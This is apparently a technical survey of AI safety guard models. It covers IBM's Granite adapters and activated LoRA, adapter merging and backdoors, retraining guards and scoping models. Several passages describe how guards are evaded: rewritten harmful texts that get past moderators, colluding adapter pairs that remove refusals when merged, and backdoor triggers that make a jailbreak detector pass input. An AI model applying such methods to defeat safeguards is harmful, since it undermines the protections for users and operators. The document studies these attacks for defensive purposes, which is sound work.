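*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested whether attacks built against four small toxicity classifiers also work on Llama Guard 2. On a dataset containing hate speech, which Llama Guard 2's policy covers, the attacks transferred 31% to 42% of the time for toxic texts and 8% to 15% of the time overall. On another dataset they transferred only 1.8% to 3.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence that Llama Guard 2 resists them. Its policy doesn't cover mere rudeness, so it recognised only about 6.5% of that dataset's toxic texts before any attack, and the attacks could hardly make it miss more.

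Attacks that reword a message transfer better still between moderators. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) describes strategies for rewriting harmful texts the way a person might to evade moderation. The researchers tested 1,000 rewrites built against each moderator, unchanged, on other moderators, and 48.7% to 55.4% remained readable and got through. The rewrites kept roughly 70% of their original success rate.

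In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) built adversarial prompts using open chatbots, without targeting any guard. Neither Llama Guard 3 nor Llama Guard 4 reliably stopped these prompts, and neither did OpenAI's hosted moderation service.

Attackers may not need to develop their attacks on another model first. In *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), researchers sent about 600,000 queries to three commercial image-moderation services. They used seven simple transformations that required no knowledge of the models, and all three services were vulnerable. Kanwat's attack on gpt-oss-safeguard likewise used neither the model's weights nor its scores.

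The objection is therefore right about finely tuned pixel changes, which exploit the details of one model, but mostly wrong about rewording and other simple disguises, which exploit weaknesses that many guards share. Keeping the weights secret protects an operator against false alarms from altered photos, but much less against rephrased harmful requests.

The weights of a hosted guard may be public. Meta's own moderation service uses Llama Guard 4, and other companies host the same model. An attacker who knows or guesses which guard a service runs can download a copy and develop the attack on it. The white-box results then apply almost directly, unless the operator has retrained the guard or processes the input in a way that disrupts the attack.

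## Adapters built for a single task

A service that puts Llama Guard in front of its chatbot has to run two models. IBM offers a cheaper arrangement, in which one general model answers users and small adapters temporarily turn it into a checker. Each adapter does one task and works only with a particular base model and at a particular point in the conversation, so its prescribed mode of use has more conditions than a guard model's.

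### From experiment to product

IBM first called these adapters "intrinsics" and now calls them "adapter functions". Like a software function, each one takes a defined input and returns a defined output, according to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*.

The first release, in 2024, was a single adapter with three tasks: estimating how likely an answer is to be correct, detecting answers that the source documents don't support, and detecting unsafe requests. IBM wrote in the model card, *Granite 3.0 8B Instruct*, that it was "NOT recommending" the adapter for real deployments. In a 2025 card for a jailbreak detector, *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct*, IBM Research presented the adapter as an experiment, with no promise of support or performance.

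IBM's *Granite 3.3 Security Library*, also from 2025, has six adapters. Five detect jailbreaks, attempts to extract the system prompt, personal information in answers, leaks from retrieved documents, and faulty function calls. The sixth restricts the model to summarising. IBM labels all of them experimental except the function-call checker.

The label no longer appears in the overview of IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* (2026). The library has four adapters. One looks for the same kinds of harm as Granite Guardian. Another checks a text against a policy and can return "Ambiguous" for unclear cases. The other two detect and correct factual errors.

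In May 2026, IBM combined these four adapters and eight others with its general model Granite 4.1 8B in a single file, documented in IBM's *granite-switch-4.1-8b-preview*. Instead of discouraging operators, IBM now says they should test each adapter on their own use cases, filter content for their field and monitor the outputs, because the safety adapters are "not a substitute for application-level safety testing". The file is still a preview, and IBM Research calls the software that builds it experimental.

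An adapter can make a small model much more accurate at a specific task. When IBM Research prompted Granite 4.1 3B to judge whether answers obeyed a list of requirements, the model's balanced accuracy was 51%, barely better than guessing. With the adapter for this task, it was 84%.

### How activated LoRA works

When a language model reads a token, each layer computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens. The software caches them so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new token. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes the weights that produce the keys and values, so the adapted model can't use the cached ones. To check a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the system has to process all 10,000 again.

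Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this cost by switching the adapter on partway through the text. The software adds a short invocation sequence to the end of the conversation, and only the tokens from there on use the changed weights. If the sequence starts at position s, the key for the token at position t is:

k(t) = W x(t) if t < s

k(t) = (W + BA) x(t) if t ≥ s

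Here x(t) is the layer's input for that token, W is the original weight matrix and BA is the adapter's correction. Values and queries are computed the same way, each with their own matrices. A token's query is the set of numbers used to search the earlier keys.

Suppose a user asks a question, the base model answers, and the operator wants to know how likely the answer is to be correct. The conversation is 1,000 tokens long. The invocation sequence for this task has four tokens, which open a new role named "certainty" in place of the usual assistant role.

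| Position | Text | Weights | Work for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | System prompt, question and answer | Original | None, because the cache already holds the keys and values |
| 1,001 to 1,004 | Invocation sequence | Original plus adapter | Read four tokens |
| 1,005 | A digit, such as 8 | Original plus adapter | Write one token |

The digits 0 to 9 stand for 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, so an 8 means 85%. If the user asks something else, the base model can continue from position 1,000, unaffected by the check. Several adapters can share one stored conversation.

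Greenewald and colleagues timed 16-token checks on seven models. Activated adapters were roughly 2 to 7 times as fast as ordinary ones after prompts of 250 tokens, and more than 20 times as fast for most models after the longest prompts.

The method is limited because the adapter can't change how the model processes the conversation, only how it processes what comes afterwards. Greenewald and colleagues compared activated and ordinary adapters on seven tasks with four models each and found a median difference in accuracy of zero, but individual results varied widely. On a Hindi task with Llama 3.1 8B, the activated adapter scored 35% and the ordinary one 86%, while on Bengali hate speech the activated one scored 15 points higher. Much of this variation may be noise from small datasets, but an operator can't assume that a particular adapter will match the average.

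Greenewald and colleagues report very little difference between the activated adapter and the ordinary one in detecting jailbreaks. The activated adapter missed 13.7% of jailbreaks and the ordinary one 10.2%, with false-positive rates of 1.3% and 1.1%. A security team might not consider the difference in misses small, since the activated adapter missed about a third more. Both detectors learned to recognise social tricks such as role-play, so these rates may not hold for attacks that encode the request.

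The adapter reads the conversation through the base model's processing, so a jailbreak that disrupts this processing could also affect the check. But sharing the processing might help the defender, as it seemed to for LADE, the defence that looks for signs of harm in the main model's probabilities. IBM's test included no adaptive attacks, so it can't show whether sharing helps or hurts the defender.

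IBM's *Granite Switch* applies the method to 12 adapters at once, giving each its own control token in place of the invocation sequence. An extra layer detects the token and selects which adapter the rest of the model applies. Unlike an ordinary adapter, which affects every input, an activated one has no effect on anything before its token. This limits only where the adapter acts, so it will still return a verdict on a language or topic it was never trained to judge.

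### What the prescribed mode includes

An operator has to use the adapter with the right base model, invoke it correctly and at the right point in the conversation, and interpret its output correctly. Researchers have measured some of the consequences of using the wrong base model or misreading the output, though with other developers' adapters. The evidence about invoking the adapter incorrectly or at the wrong point comes from documentation and reasoning from the design.

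An adapter may not fit a new base model at all. *Heirloom* (2026) describes an upgrade in which the new model has fewer layers, different matrices in most of them, and different token IDs. An old adapter then has nothing to attach to, and the software will probably refuse to load it.

A smaller update is riskier because the adapter still loads. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated updates by training Llama 3.1 8B further, then reused old adapters on the updated models. In a test of sorting documents into 20 topics, the updated model scored 3.7% without an adapter, 35.6% with the old adapter unchanged, and 76.2% with a newly trained one. In another experiment, the old adapter worked best on the model updated the most times, so the kind of update may matter more than the number. None of the tasks was a safety check, but a jailbreak detector could presumably lose accuracy in the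 same way while still returning a normal-looking "yes" or "no".

Greenewald and colleagues also restrict the certainty adapter to scoring answers from its own base model. If someone pasted in an answer from another chatbot, the adapter would still return a digit, but there would be no reason to trust that digit.

If the invocation is missing, the base model runs unmodified, according to the model card *granite switch 4.0 350m demo*. A web page for the same small model, *Granite Switch 4.0 350M*, runs each input with and without the adapter, and returns structured output with it and rambling prose without it. In a safety check, the base model would therefore answer or refuse the user's message, much like the two guards in Young's test that sometimes behaved as chatbots.

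Naming the wrong role when calling the adapter is harder to notice. In the 2024 release, the adapter answers "Y" or "N" both when it checks for unsafe requests and when it checks for unsupported answers, so a programmer who made this mistake would still get a valid answer, but for the wrong check. Operators should also prevent users from typing control tokens into their messages, since the switching layer scans the input for these tokens.

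The right position depends on the task:

| What the adapter detects | What must come before the invocation |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, attempts to extract the system prompt | The user's message |
| Questions that the documents can't answer | The documents and the user's message |
| Personal information, leaks from documents | The base model's answer |
| Faulty function calls | The request, the list of tools and the proposed call |
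| Factual errors | The sources and the answer |

A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so if the operator invokes the personal-information detector before the answer exists, the detector has nothing to examine but will probably return a label anyway. Too much text may also cause trouble, and IBM told developers using the 2024 adapter to hide irrelevant parts of long conversations from each check. IBM also required a system prompt and calibrated the certainty percentages with one particular wording of it, so a different prompt could make them inaccurate.

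The last condition is that an adapter needs a parser that matches its output. Depending on the adapter, IBM's return a letter, a digit, a structured record or a whole paragraph. The 2024 adapter may keep generating text after its one-token answer, and IBM told users to ignore the extra text.

Jha (2026), in *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, trained an adapter for the smallest Qwen3Guard on data that recorded safety as a choice between two values. The finished adapter never returned the guard's third label, "controversial", which the original guard had used for 122 of 2,275 test texts. An operator's setting to let controversial texts through would still appear in the software but would do nothing. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this problem and shown an improvement, because the share of harmful texts caught rose from 71.5% to 79.3% with almost no change in false positives.

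IBM's software library Mellea handles much of this by inserting the control token and allowing only valid outputs. IBM Research says the combination turns text generation into a "reliable, deterministic programming function". This fits the output's format but not the judgement behind it. Forcing the output into a valid form can also hide mistakes, as it can with Granite Guardian.

### Correction adapters

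IBM restricts Granite Guardian to yes-or-no scoring, but it has also released two adapters that make a Granite Guardian model write. Both correct an answer after the guard has flagged it. The table compares their cards with the one for a separate factuality detector, IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 8B Factuality Detection*, which is a retrained model:

| | Factuality detector | Factuality corrector | Harm corrector |
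|---|---|---|---|
| Built on | Granite 3.2 8B Instruct | Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | Granite Guardian 3.2 5B |
| Output | Yes or no | A corrected answer | A rewritten answer |
| Strict rule | Scoring mode only | Correction mode only | None |
| Warning about attacks | Yes | Yes | No |

IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B Factuality Correction LoRA* includes an example in which a chatbot describes Ozzy Osbourne as alive and preparing for a tour, while the source document reports his death in July 2025. The guard first compares the answer with the document. If it returns "Yes", meaning it found an error, the software loads the adapter and sends the question, document and answer again. This prompt still ends with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No", but it is followed by a marker that opens a "correction" role, and the adapter writes a new answer. Because the marker has to override the written instruction,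 there is good reason to keep the template unchanged.

The two correction adapters are consistent with IBM's rule for the guard, because they change the weights and have their own training. But the best way to enforce that rule is to discard everything except the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which isn't possible with these adapters because someone has to read the corrections. A successful attack could therefore put harmful text in front of a user.

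IBM acknowledges on both cards that no built-in safeguard guarantees a safe correction, and suggests running the result through a guard model again. Neither card's sample code does this. The check would catch some bad corrections, but a guard that tends to miss some type of harm could also miss it in the corrected text. Using a different company's guard for the second check would probably be safer.

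The factuality corrector is supposed to return nothing if the answer is already sound, but its sample code expects a correction and stops with an error when there isn't one. The detector's code labels unexpected output "Failed", as Granite Guardian's does.

The harm corrector has a looser statement of intended use, although it handles more dangerous material. The scope of use in IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5b Harm Correction LoRA* covers the purpose, the required guard model and the temperature setting, which controls randomness. IBM evaluated the adapter by having three language models choose between the correction and the original. They chose the correction in 99.5% of cases for social bias and 97.8% for violence, but only 74.9% for unethical behaviour. These figures don't show how many corrections were safe, since a correction can be better than the original and still be harmful.

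The factuality results are easier to interpret. On IBM's own test set, correction raised the share of claims supported by the source from 50% to 81%, so about a fifth still lacked support. The adapter depends on the guard to find the errors. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from that test set, the guard would rank them correctly about 72% of the time.

In the 2026 library, IBM moved factuality correction to a general model, Granite 4.0 Micro, so a guard no longer has to write the corrected text. The library has no corrector for harmful content.

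### Merging adapters

Granite Switch applies one adapter at a time. Many users instead merge several by adding their corrections to the base model's weights, so with two adapters W becomes W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging can dilute safety behaviour when one adapter teaches refusals and another teaches a skill. It recommends reporting the worst result on any task, because an average can hide a drop on one task.

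An attacker can also create this failure deliberately. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, built pairs of adapters that seem harmless alone but remove a model's refusals when someone merges them. The attacker needs the base model's weights and a public site to upload to, but never touches the victim's prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that Llama 3 8B answered, as judged by HarmBench's own classifier:

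| Adapters on Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Writing style (colluding) | 0.9 |
| Mathematics (colluding) | 1.6 |
| Writing style and mathematics, merged | 60.5 |
| Coding (harmless) | 16.0 |
| Coding and writing style, merged | 16.4 |
| Coding and mathematics, merged | 4.3 |

Used alone, each colluding adapter made the model look safer and improved it at the adapter's advertised task. The merged model did about as well as the original on a general knowledge test. Ding found the same pattern with two other models. The coding adapter was not designed to cause harm, but it also nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers.

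A site that tests each upload separately would miss such a pair. Testing all pairs among 10,000 adapters would take about 50 million tests, and Ding's attack also worked with groups of three and four. The attacker's practical obstacle is getting someone to merge the right adapters. Ding suggests that the attacker could recommend the combination in the model card, so a user who followed the intended-use statement would trigger the attack.

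This result shouldn't apply directly to Granite Switch, which never adds two corrections together and doesn't let one adapter read another's stored keys and values. That is an inference from the design, since Ding tested only merging. Operators who merge adapters can reduce the risk by testing the exact combination they will deploy.

### Adapters from unknown developers

Granite Switch also accepts adapters from other developers. People who download one can inspect its weights but can't verify its training data, its training procedure or who made it, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out. The developer could have added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A jailbreak detector with a backdoor might score well on every public benchmark and still mark any message that contains the trigger as safe.

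Merging adapters can also spread backdoors. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers merged a malicious adapter with useful ones. The result kept both the hidden behaviour and the useful skill, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Researchers have proposed defences that don't require knowing the trigger. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looks for statistical signs of tampering in the weights. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the adapted model with the trusted base model and steers the adapted model's behaviour back towards the base model's while it runs. Adapters still need testing even when these defences are used. When Ding ran an earlier weight-based detector, PEFTGuard, on two colluding adapters, it classified both as harmless, probably because its training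 data contained nothing like them.

Operators can avoid some of this risk by using adapters from a developer they trust and checking that the files are genuine. IBM signs the Granite Switch model and provides a command that detects changes made after release. A valid signature shows where the files came from but doesn't show how well the adapters work. The command skips the model card, so someone who redistributes the model could delete IBM's advice about testing and the check would still succeed.

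## Guard models retrained for a new domain

Removing an adapter restores the original model, but many operators retrain the guard model itself, which changes it permanently. They may have a good reason, such as teaching it about financial fraud, and may keep using the official template, but the developer's test results no longer apply to the retrained model. In a 2026 experiment, training on harmless text alone seemed to destroy one of IBM's Granite Guardian models. The experiment has serious flaws, and few operators would choose the kind of retraining it tested.

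### What general guards miss

Technical language can hide a harmful request. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the assessed value of an asset to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to obscure large haircuts may want to mislead investors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, built a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law, and trained their own guard for these fields. The table compares F1 scores on this specialist test with averages on public safety benchmarks:

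| Guard model | Public prompts | Specialist prompts | Public responses | Specialist responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard 7B | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.2 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 77.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.9 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.4 | 17.3 | 58.0 | 9.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 36.7 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 0.6 |

The shortfall varies by model. WildGuard did about as well on specialist text as on public benchmarks, while ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service missed almost everything. Their policies probably explain much of this, since ExpGuard's 13 categories include fraud and unqualified professional advice, which many moderation tools don't screen for. Some labels are also debatable. Choi and colleagues label a question about risk-free arbitrage betting as harmful, though they acknowledge that the practice isn't always illegal. Bankers among the researchers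 checked the finance labels, but the medical and legal labels come from language models alone.

ExpGuard also had an advantage because its specialist training data came from the same process as the test. Without that data, its score on specialist prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's. Its score on responses fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, so something else must explain its lead there.

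Labelled examples can also improve an existing guard. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports that further training raised Llama Guard 2's accuracy on the paper's test from 68% to 88%, but warns that teaching a guard about a new threat can make it worse at detecting old ones. *LiSA* (2026) proposes leaving the guard unchanged and organising user reports of its mistakes into reusable guidance. Operators can also write a policy for a guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard, though it performs poorly when the rules depend on each other.

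### Three guards trained on harmless instructions

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues retrained Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions with answers. They used rank-8 LoRA on models compressed to 4 bits per weight. They made three passes through the data in batches of 32, or about 188 updates.

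They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort the replies into refusals, harmful answers and "ambiguous" replies that were neither. They also retrained each guard with a penalty meant to preserve its safety. The table gives percentages of replies, and a similarity index called CKA that compares each model's internal activity with the original's:

| Guard model | Training | Refused | Answered | Ambiguous | CKA |
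|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 85 | 0 | 15 | 1.00 |
| | Alpaca | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.00 |
| | Alpaca with penalty | 75 | 5 | 20 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 5 | 5 | 90 | 1.00 |
| | Alpaca | 15 | 10 | 75 | 0.83 |
| | Alpaca with penalty | 25 | 10 | 65 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | Original | 35 | 0 | 65 | 1.00 |
| | Alpaca | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0.83 |
| | Alpaca with penalty | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0.86 |

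*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which fewer than 100 training steps on ordinary instructions also sharply reduced refusals in chat models. Hossain and colleagues argue that guards are even more fragile because their representation of harm is concentrated in a few internal directions. They compare a fall of 85 percentage points in Granite Guardian's rate with falls of about 55 points in chat models. But WildGuard's rate fell by only 30 points and Llama Guard's rose, so only one of the three guards supports the argument, and it was also the smallest.

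### How the study measured internal damage

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, called its activation. Hossain and colleagues recorded the activation of the last token in each of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, though only 58 of the 80 prompts were distinct. They looked for the directions in which the activations of the two groups differ.

To illustrate the method, suppose a layer has only two numbers per activation, so each prompt is a point on a plane. Two harmful prompts are at (4, 1) and (4, 3), and two harmless ones are at (0, 1) and (0, 3).

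1. Find the average of each group and subtract one from the other. The averages are (4, 2) and (0, 2), so the difference is (4, 0).
2. Subtract each group's average from its own points. This leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1) in both groups.
3. Stack these rows in a table, together with copies of the difference multiplied by five, (20, 0).
4. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the direction in which the rows extend furthest, then the next furthest at right angles to it, and so on.

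The first direction here is horizontal and separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second is vertical and only separates prompts within the same group. Hossain and colleagues kept 32 directions per layer and called them the safety subspace, but only the first is sure to reflect the difference between the groups. Most of the others probably describe ordinary variation between prompts, such as their topic.

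To measure drift, the researchers calculated how far retraining had moved the activations along these directions. They used CKA (centred kernel alignment) to compare the arrangement of the points before and after. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) gives the formula for its linear version:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the old and new activations, one row per prompt, with each column's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the new activations differ from the old ones only by a shift, rotation or uniform resizing.

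If retraining moves the harmful points in the example onto the harmless ones, the distance between the groups falls to zero, but CKA is 16 / (16.5 × 4), or about 0.24, because the points still differ vertically. If all four points instead move ten units to the right, the drift is large but CKA stays at 1.

Granite Guardian's CKA of 0.00 therefore suggests that its last layer lost more than the distinction between harmful and harmless. The study also reports 0.00 for the distance between the groups and for the similarity in direction between old and new activations. These values would fit a layer that produced almost the same output for every prompt. Such an extreme result after 188 updates could be a numerical fault rather than forgetting, and Hossain and colleagues report no repeated runs that could help rule this out.

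A high CKA doesn't guarantee safety either. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that ordinary training on harmless finance data raised the success rate of attacks on a chat model from 4.5% to 81%. Average CKA stayed above 0.988 in these experiments, slightly higher than the 0.983 that Hossain and colleagues present as evidence that Granite Guardian recovered.

### The proposed repair

The penalty is called Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization. During retraining, the model tries to minimise:

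total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

To calculate the penalty, the software compares the activations of the retrained and original models on the 80 prompts. It takes the change along each of the 32 directions, multiplies it by that direction's importance, squares the result and adds up the squares. The model's weights can change freely as long as these activations stay close to the original ones. An older method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to important weights instead. It did little to protect the model in the finance experiment in *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, where attacks still succeeded 78.5% of the time.

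The importance values are the weakest part of the design. Fisher information normally measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on a parameter. Hossain and colleagues instead average the squared activation along each direction, which measures only how large the activation is. In the example, their formula gives the horizontal direction an importance of 1.23 and the vertical direction 0.77. If all four points were ten units higher, the values would be 0.10 and 1.90, although the horizontal direction would still be the only one that separates harmful from harmless.

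The strength λ starts at 0.1 and is meant to rise when learning the task conflicts with preserving safety. But the smoothing formula limits each adjustment to 2.5%, and λ is adjusted only once every 20 updates, so it could rise by only about 25% over the whole run. Conflict may also be an unreliable warning of harm to safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that training on even the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety left chat models open to more than 52% of attacks.

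The penalty appears to have restored most of Granite Guardian's refusals, but the evidence about its internal structure is inconsistent. The study's table puts the recovered distance between harmful and harmless prompts at 11.36, or 93% of the original 12.19. A chart of the same layer puts it at 2.80, only 14% of an original 20.39. CKA also seems to have been measured on the same prompts whose representations the penalty was designed to preserve, so a high value isn't surprising.

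In a larger test, Llama Guard 3 judged WildGuard's replies to harmful requests from four benchmarks. The share of harmful replies rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary retraining but fell to 3.6% after retraining with the penalty. These percentages fit 36, 67 and 14 replies out of 392. Hossain and colleagues don't report how well any model learned the Alpaca task, and a penalty that stopped the guard from learning anything could have preserved its refusals just as well. They also promise to test each part of the method separately but report no such results.

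### What a refusal means for a classifier

A guard model is supposed to classify content, not refuse requests. When Llama Guard correctly classifies a harmful prompt, it returns "unsafe" and a category code, which a search for phrases like "I can't help" would miss. Of the original model's replies, 90% were counted as "ambiguous", and many of those may have been correct verdicts. Measured by refusal rate, retraining on Alpaca improved Llama Guard, because the rate rose from 5% to 15%.

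Granite Guardian's original rate of 85% is harder to explain, because its correct verdict is just "Yes". The researchers don't describe their prompt format or list their keywords. They may have left out IBM's template, so that the model gave refusals it had learned as a chat model, or their keywords may have included "yes". If they left out the template, they were using the guard outside its prescribed mode even before retraining.

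The WildGuard test has a similar problem, since it counts harmful replies rather than harmful prompts that the guard passed as safe. An operator needs to know the guard's false-negative and false-positive rates before and after retraining, measured with the official template, but the study reports neither rate.

### Lost format or lost judgement

Alpaca's answers are ordinary text, so training on them teaches a guard to answer questions instead of returning verdicts. This is closer to turning the guard back into a chatbot than to adapting it to a new field, although Hossain and colleagues present it as a realistic case of such adaptation. A bank that wanted better fraud detection would normally train on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, as Choi and colleagues did.

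A guard that no longer returns "Yes" or "No" may still be able to tell harmful text from harmless. The sample code in IBM's card for Granite Guardian 3.0 can help check this, because it calculates a risk score even for replies that it labels "Failed". If most replies fail but harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, the guard can still tell them apart at least partly, even though it no longer follows the output format.

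*InstructReplay* (2026) found this kind of split in three small chat models. Training on new facts made their written answers much worse but barely changed their scores on a knowledge test based on probabilities. Granite Guardian's CKA of zero is evidence that it lost more than its format, but only if the measurement is sound.

Measuring the fall in CKA separately on harmful and harmless prompts would also help. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* divides the fall on harmful prompts by the fall on harmless ones. A ratio above 1 suggests damage specific to safety, while a ratio below 1 suggests the model has mainly adapted to a new format. Hossain and colleagues don't report this ratio.

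### Mixing in the original task

An alternative to a special penalty is to include examples of the guard's original task in the new training data. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this, but the results for ExpGuard suggest it would help. About two thirds of ExpGuard's 56,653 training examples were general rather than specialist. When Choi and colleagues removed the general examples written by people, ExpGuard's score fell from 85.7 to 81.3 on public prompts and from 78.5 to 73.9 on public responses. This evidence is indirect because they trained a new guard rather than retraining an old one.

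*FinGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for financial rules whose training data didn't cover general safety. The guard still scored slightly higher on general safety benchmarks than Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from. But Qwen3-8B is a general-purpose model, not a guard, so this doesn't show whether an existing guard would stay as good at general safety after being retrained for a new domain.

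Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested mixing directly on two chat models. They trained each on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In some runs, they added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. The model either learned the supplied answers or learned to copy its original output probabilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered and of alarming but harmless requests refused:

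| Training | Mistral, harmful answered | Mistral, harmless refused | Llama 3, harmful answered | Llama 3, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| With supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| With original probabilities | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |

Both methods prevented the loss of safety, but using supplied answers made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. In a guard, the equivalent would be many false positives. Copying the original probabilities keeps the old behaviour, including its mistakes, so it looks more suitable for a guard that already works well. In two further runs with Mistral, raising the share of harmless safety examples from 30% to 50% reduced unnecessary refusals by 11 to 15 points but increased harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

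These results also weaken the case for judging a model's safety by its internal geometry. The version of Mistral trained to copy the probabilities kept its refusal direction almost unchanged (0.976 similarity to the original). The version trained on supplied answers had a similarity of only 0.718, yet it answered far fewer harmful requests.

### What the documentation tells operators

IBM's scope of use for Granite Guardian 3.0 doesn't mention retraining. Its central rule covers only how to run the model, in a prescribed mode that uses the official template and returns yes or no. An operator who trains the guard on labelled examples in that template can still follow the rule, because the model still returns yes or no. Training it on Alpaca takes it outside the prescribed mode even if the template stays the same, because the model no longer reliably returns yes or no. IBM's warning about harmful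 output might cover this second case, but it doesn't mention that training on harmless text could cause such output.

Meta treats retraining as a normal use. Its documentation for *Llama Guard 3 1B* has a section on fine-tuning, and the licence allows users to modify the model. However, Meta's published error rates apply only to the original weights. After retraining, an operator has to measure misses and false alarms again, on both the new domain and the original categories, and probably choose a new threshold.

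## Training a model to refuse everything outside its task

A rule in a model card works only if operators read and follow it. Developers can also try to build the limit into the model by training it to do its own task and refuse everything else, which IBM researchers call scoping. In their tests on general language models, the methods that refused the largest number of unfamiliar off-topic requests usually refused some valid ones too.

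### What scoping means

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) addresses the common problem of assistants that answer requests outside their intended use. For example, a company's shopping assistant, built on a general model, gives coding advice to anyone who asks.

The revised version of *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2026) defines the goal formally. Let D be the set of relevant requests, R the set of ordinary answers and ⊥ a refusal. A scoped model is a function f that maps every request q as follows:

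f(q) ∈ R if q is in D

f(q) = ⊥ if q is not in D

Developers can't list every irrelevant request, so they train the model on samples of requests it should answer (the accept set) and requests it should refuse (the reject set). This training should not make the model's answers to valid requests worse. A model limited to summarising must still write good summaries, whereas a guard model only has to return the right label.

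Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse a small share of all possible requests. Scoping teaches it to refuse all but a small share, so the reject set can cover only a tiny part of what the model should refuse. The main test is therefore how the model handles kinds of request that were not in its training data.

Yunis and colleagues used ten categories of request. Eight were tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks, such as summarising, judging the sentiment of reviews and detecting toxic comments. The other two were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Alpaca, the mixed instructions that Hossain and colleagues used to retrain guards. Training normally used 2,048 prompts that the model should accept and 2,048 that it should reject.

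### The methods

The simplest method is to tell the model in a system prompt to answer only requests about one task, such as sentiment analysis, and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. Yunis and colleagues also used this prompt with all the other methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct answers for the accept set and the fixed refusal for the reject set. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the model on pairs of replies, making one more probable relative to the other. Each pair contains a real answer and the refusal, with the answer preferred for valid requests and the refusal preferred for irrelevant ones.

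A probe leaves the language model unchanged. It is a small neural network that accepts or rejects each request based on the model's activations, averaged over the whole request at each layer. The model answers only the requests that the probe accepts. A probe is much like an input guard, except that it uses the model's activations and checks for relevance rather than harm.

Circuit breakers come from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, who designed them to stop models from producing harmful text. The training changes the model's activations so that it can't use them to continue a harmful answer. Yunis and colleagues did the same for irrelevant requests. For a request x, let r(x) be the original model's activations at chosen layers and r′(x) the retrained model's. The training minimises two losses:

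accept loss = ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖²

reject loss = max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x)))

total loss = α × accept loss + β × reject loss

The accept loss keeps the activations for valid requests where they were. The reject loss uses the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The weights α and β change during training. In Zou and colleagues' schedule, the weight on the reject loss starts high and falls by half, while the weight on the accept loss rises from zero to that same halved level.

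Suppose a layer has only two numbers per activation, and an irrelevant request originally produces (3, 4). If training leaves the activation unchanged, its cosine with the original is 1, and so is the reject loss. If training moves it to (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both 0. Moving it further, to (−3, −4), leaves the loss at 0 because the loss can't be negative. For a valid request, a move from (3, 4) to (3, 5) would add an accept loss of 1.

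A circuit breaker makes the model's output incoherent rather than producing a polite refusal, because the later layers receive activations they can't usefully process. When Yunis and colleagues asked a model scoped to sentiment analysis for a letter to its younger self, it wrote "words TV" over and over. They counted such output as a refusal, but an operator would need extra software to replace it with a proper message.

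They also tried fine-tuning a model first and adding circuit breakers afterwards. Every method that changed the model did so through a LoRA adapter.

### Requests unlike the training examples

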